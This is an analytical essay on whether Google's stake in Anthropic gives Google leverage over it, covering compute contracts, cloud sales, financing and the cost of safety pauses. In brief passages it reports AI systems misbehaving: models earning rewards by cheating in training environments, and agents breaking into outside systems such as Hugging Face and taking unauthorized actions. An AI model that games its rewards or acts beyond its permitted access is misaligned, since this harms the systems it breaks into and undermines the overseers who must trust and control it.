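If other investors would have funded Anthropic anyway, Google deserves less credit for the safety research as well as less blame for the harm. Google's $10 billion in November 2026 added almost nothing to what Anthropic could have raised elsewhere, so it probably made little difference to safety in either direction. Google's money added much more in 2022 and 2023, when it may have helped to establish a strong new competitor as well as a large safety research program.

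Whether S exceeds H depends on a judgment that no benchmark can settle. People who expect other developers to build dangerous systems soon whatever Anthropic does will value having a more careful company among them, while those who think time is the scarcest resource will count every month lost to competition as a serious harm. Even Anthropic's staff disagree about this. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that Jacob Coxon left the company in September 2026, accusing AI developers of "gambling with our lives".

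The favorable view would be stronger if Anthropic could use its resources to slow down when its models became too dangerous. But according to thezvi's reading of the prospectus, the company expects to lose to its rivals unless AI takes over the work of improving AI. Tom's Hardware reports that Anthropic would pause only if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same. More money from Google helps Anthropic keep up with those developers, but it can't make them agree to pause.

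## Does the arrangement make Anthropic dependent on Google?

Google can't outvote Anthropic's founders, but it could still strongly influence the company. Suppose Google wanted Anthropic to release a new model in June, while Anthropic wanted to test it until September. If Google controlled Anthropic, it could order the release. If Anthropic depended on Google, Anthropic could refuse, but it would risk losing chips, customers or money that it would struggle to replace. If instead both companies wanted the June release because it would increase sales of Claude, they would have a shared interest, and Google would not need to apply pressure.

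Outsiders would see the same early release in every case. Dependence becomes visible only when the two companies want different things, and they probably settle most disagreements in private.

Carrying out a threat would also hurt Google. If it withheld something and Anthropic's value fell by $10 billion, Google's 13.4% stake would lose about $1.3 billion, and Google might lose compute sales too. A supplier without shares would lose only the sales. In this narrow respect, Google's stake makes it a safer supplier for Anthropic than a competitor without one.

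### Compute

Google could pressure Anthropic through compute, sales, its knowledge of Anthropic's prices, and future financing. Compute matters most because it is the hardest to replace.

Anthropic can leave its Google contract only over a serious, unfixed breach, but the clause that sets this limit also restrains Google. If Google withheld capacity it had promised, Anthropic might have grounds to end the whole contract. Google has more freedom over what it has not promised, such as extra chips during a shortage or good terms on the next generation of TPUs. Anthropic warns investors that cloud providers could favor their own models when allocating compute, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*.

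Anthropic says in its prospectus that moving work to other providers could also make its computing less efficient, Hindustan Times reports. A model needs more chips to do the same work if its software is poorly suited to them. Claude already runs on Amazon's and Nvidia's chips, so Anthropic would not have to adapt it from scratch. The main difficulty would be finding enough spare capacity.

SpaceX is the largest recent alternative to Google, but its contracts are less secure. According to Zinner, either company can cancel with 90 days' notice after initial periods that end in January and March 2027. Anthropic could cancel if demand fell, and SpaceX, which has its own AI business, could cancel to take the chips back.

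Anthropic also relies on Google's chip designs outside its contract with Google Cloud. It has $161.2 billion of equipment leases with Broadcom, probably mostly for TPUs. Together with the $121.3 billion minimum it owes Google, that is about $282 billion, just under a third of the $895.4 billion that Anthropic has committed to spend on computing and infrastructure, according to Boston 25 News' *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing*. Google can't simply switch off chips that Anthropic leases from another company, but it has a lot of influence over how good the next TPUs are and who gets them first.

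### Sales and prices

Sales through Amazon, Google and Microsoft made up 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, or about $7.8 billion. If a third of those sales came through Google, and Google stopped offering Claude, about $900 million a month would be at risk at the third quarter's rate of sales. If half of the customers who had bought through Google moved to another cloud or bought directly from Anthropic, the company would lose about $450 million a month, or 8% of its revenue, which would hurt but which it could survive.

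Anthropic's direct contracts with customers should make such a move easier. Anthropic sets the prices and delivers the service even when a cloud provider sends the bill, though the provider then holds some of Anthropic's cash for a while. At the end of 2025, cloud partners were responsible for collecting 60% of the $909 million that customers owed, up from 42% a year earlier, according to Reuters. Anthropic warned that disputes or delays could hurt its cash flow, though it now has enough money to wait for a late payment.

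Selling through the clouds has also become expensive. Anthropic's fees to channel partners, a group that includes the cloud providers, were $2.7 billion higher in the first half of 2026 than a year earlier. If nearly all of that went to the three clouds, they kept about 35 cents of each dollar of Anthropic's sales they handled, roughly twice the 16 cents that Reuters calculated for Amazon and Google in 2025. Other partners may have received part of the money, so the clouds' share could be well below that. A large increase in their share would suggest that they have strong bargaining power as sellers.

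Because Google sells Claude, it can also see Anthropic's prices and commercial terms. Anthropic warns that this could affect how much compute the cloud providers give it and how hard they sell its products.

This knowledge helps Google compete, but it would not by itself make Anthropic give in to a demand. It gives Google more leverage when combined with Google's role as a supplier of compute. If Google could tell from Claude's sales that Anthropic was running short of capacity, it could bargain harder over Anthropic's next order for compute.

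### Future financing

Google has little leverage from the $10 billion it has promised but not yet paid. That amount is about 4% of the combined total of what Anthropic held at the end of September and what it raised at the listing.

Part of this money depends on Anthropic meeting targets for its revenue over the previous 12 months. These targets could still discourage caution, because sales that Anthropic gives up for safety don't count toward them. But a short interruption would probably not matter much. Anthropic's revenue over the 12 months to September was about $35 billion, according to thezvi, so losing a month of sales at the latest rate would reduce that total by about 16%. If Anthropic missed a target as a result, Google could delay money that Anthropic does not currently need.

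### What a pause would cost

Anthropic has to pay for most of its compute even if it decides to slow down. About $70 billion of its spending commitments, or about $5.83 billion a month, fall due in the year after September 2026. Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* gives third-quarter revenue of $16.96 billion, or about $5.65 billion a month. At that rate, the commitments would slightly exceed Anthropic's revenue.

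Pausing training does not necessarily reduce sales, because customers can keep using the existing models. Anthropic could use some of the idle chips to serve more customers, since it has had more demand than it can meet. Withholding a finished model is more likely to reduce sales, because customers who want the best available model may go to OpenAI or Google. Withdrawing models already on sale would reduce revenue immediately.

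The table compares three cases. The loss of a fifth of sales in the second is an invented figure.

| What Anthropic stops | Monthly revenue | Revenue minus committed spending |
|---|---|---|
| Training only | $5.65 billion | −$0.18 billion |
| The release of a new model, losing a fifth of sales to rivals | $4.52 billion | −$1.31 billion |
| All sales of Claude | $0 | −$5.83 billion |

These figures leave out salaries and other costs, but the $131.9 billion in cash and investments that Anthropic held before the listing would cover the committed spending for more than 22 months without any sales. The company can afford to stop training for several months or hold back a model, though falling behind its competitors would hurt it more than the expense.

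If Anthropic paid the minimum it owes Google evenly over the contract, Google would receive about $1.4 billion a month, or about a quarter of the monthly bill. In a long pause, Anthropic could cancel its SpaceX capacity but would still owe Google the full minimum.

### The pauses of 2026

In 2026, Anthropic delayed pre-training of a new frontier model by more than a month, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO*. Pre-training is the first major stage of building a model, in which it learns from very large amounts of data. Anthropic used the time to better protect its model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft. It warned investors that such pauses could delay revenue and leave it behind its competitors.

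The direct cost was probably modest. Training, research and internal use used about $1 billion of compute a month in the first half of 2026. If the delay fell in that period, a month of idle chips cost at most that much, and probably much less because other research continued. The cost of releasing the model later is harder to estimate.

This delay is weak evidence about whether Anthropic depends on Google, because Google had a good financial reason to want it. Anyone who stole the weights could run Claude without paying Anthropic, which would reduce the value of Google's shares in Anthropic.

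Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes other interruptions that are better evidence. In April the company froze changes for roughly a month to its reinforcement learning environments, which are sets of tasks in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards. Anthropic found problems in more than 10% of the environments, including some that let a model earn rewards by cheating.

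That spring Anthropic also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, moved some researchers out of pre-training, and stopped developing most new product features. By early summer, most teams had met the conditions for returning to their usual work. The delay to pre-training may have been part of the same campaign, although Anthropic's post does not mention it. After discovering that its models had broken into outside systems, Anthropic paused higher-risk reinforcement learning on unreleased models for several weeks.

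The April campaign began within weeks of Anthropic signing the agreement that tied some of Google's money to revenue. Anthropic's managers would have been reluctant to stop work on new features if they had been very worried about missing the revenue targets, but they had little to fear at the time. Revenue reached $11.56 billion in the second quarter, with an operating profit of $974 million. Anthropic has not yet had to make such a choice while its sales were falling.

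OpenAI, which does not have Google as a major shareholder, also paused some training, for two weeks, after its agents broke into Hugging Face. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) describes both companies as trying to show concern for safety without slowing so much that customers left for a more capable model. Neither company stopped training entirely, and Anthropic soon resumed most of the paused work under new safeguards, according to *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (Axios, 2026).

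### Amodei's case for slowing down

In September, Amodei argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that developers must slow the rate at which they improve AI models. He worried that AI had begun to speed up its own development, and that more capable agents like those that attacked Hugging Face could cause catastrophic damage. He thought an extra year or two before models reached critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the danger, provided developers used the time to make them safer.

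He said that pacing "does not mean halting model training" and proposed a plan in three steps. Developers would give outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have. Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress. Democratic governments would also try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

The only thing Anthropic committed to on its own was the evaluators. Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) objects that this lets outsiders check Anthropic's work but does not slow it down. Agreements between companies would also need help from the US government, because antitrust law restricts what competitors can agree on.

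Anthropic had already cited competition as a reason not to slow down alone, though dependence on Google could also explain why Amodei did not promise to do so. In February, when the company dropped its binding promise to halt training, its co-founder Jared Kaplan said that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Firstpost. In June the company argued that a pause by one developer would only change who leads the field, Quartz reported.

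In November, Amodei (2026) rejected a complete stop to AI development in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. He added that Anthropic would stop if it concluded that nobody could build AI safely.

These statements are weak evidence, since a company under pressure from an investor would probably not say so. But the argument about competitors would be just as strong if Google owned no Anthropic shares. Google matters to that argument mainly because it develops Gemini, which could overtake Claude during a pause.

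Google does not appear to have publicly pushed Anthropic to move faster either. Google DeepMind supported Amodei's call, and its employees were among more than 1,100 people who signed an open letter asking the US government to help create a way to slow frontier development. But Google risks little by supporting a slowdown that would bind everyone, so its support is a poor guide to how it would react if Anthropic slowed down alone.

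Amodei also wrote that Anthropic had often given up revenue or a large part of its lead for its mission. thezvi replies in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the company sometimes makes such sacrifices and sometimes does not. Anthropic's conduct in 2026 fits that description. It interrupted training and product work for weeks at a time, but it has not accepted a long slowdown while its competitors continue.

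### When the companies' interests conflict

Anthropic has made several decisions that Google probably disliked. It sells Claude through Amazon and Microsoft, rents compute from SpaceX and hired John Jumper from DeepMind. It also kept its limits on military use during the Pentagon dispute, although the government's response threatened the value of Google's stake. A company that had to keep Google happy would probably have been more careful. Britain's competition regulator, which read internal documents, also found no evidence in 2024 that Anthropic deferred to Google on commercial policy.

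Anthropic came closest to acting on Google's behalf in the search case, but it was defending its own access to Google's money. That looks more like a shared interest than obedience.

Google could also influence Anthropic without leaving a public trace. Anthropic's managers might drop a plan because they expect Google to dislike it, even if Google never asked them to. This is most likely when Anthropic needs a favor, such as earlier delivery of chips.

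### How far the protections reach

The founders' votes and the Long-Term Benefit Trust protect Anthropic well against control by Google. Google can't dismiss managers who refuse its requests, and buying more non-voting shares would not change that.

The trust may protect Anthropic's independence better than it protects safety. According to thezvi, the founders and employees together can overrule it, and it looks more like a body for good corporate governance than one specializing in AI safety. Whether Anthropic accepts a large loss for safety therefore depends mostly on its founders, who as shareholders would bear part of it.

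If Google delivered chips late, the founders' votes would not help, and Anthropic would need other suppliers. An analyst quoted in Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* thinks that Anthropic has more room for error than a smaller developer because it buys compute from Amazon, Google, Microsoft, SpaceX and others. But he distinguishes promised capacity from capacity that already has power and permits. Anthropic can't quickly replace a working Google data center with an unfinished one.

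Several suppliers can also run short at once, because Google, Amazon and Nvidia all rely on the Taiwanese company TSMC to manufacture their advanced chips. Anthropic says that TSMC has at times been unable to meet demand. Anthropic could use its cash to bid for scarce chips and wait for late ones, but not to buy chips that TSMC had no capacity to make.

### Pressure from Google, the clouds and growth

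The minimum Anthropic has committed to spend with Google is about 14% of its total spending commitments. Adding the minimums for Amazon and Microsoft brings the share to about 31%. The three cloud providers together have much more power over Anthropic than Google does alone, especially over its sales.

They also compete with each other. If Google treated Anthropic badly, Amazon could gain its business. Anthropic would be in more trouble if all three favored their own models at the same time, which could happen during a compute shortage without any agreement between them.

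The need to grow puts more pressure on Anthropic than Google does. Anthropic spent about $3.3 billion a month on compute in the third quarter, and its commitments for the following year average 77% more per month. Many of its costs are fixed even if customers cut back. Anthropic warns that slower growth could strain its finances and increase the risk of default, NDTV Profit reports. The company had an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter, after a profit in the second.

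Anthropic would face this problem with any group of suppliers. Google made it easier to take on such large commitments by offering both chips and capital, but Anthropic decided how much to order.

Anthropic would depend much more on Google in a long slump. If it could not pay its minimum, it would have to ask Google for more time. Google could demand something in return, such as a promise to train mainly on TPUs or a larger fee on sales of Claude. The founders would still have the votes to refuse, but refusing might mean defaulting on the contract.
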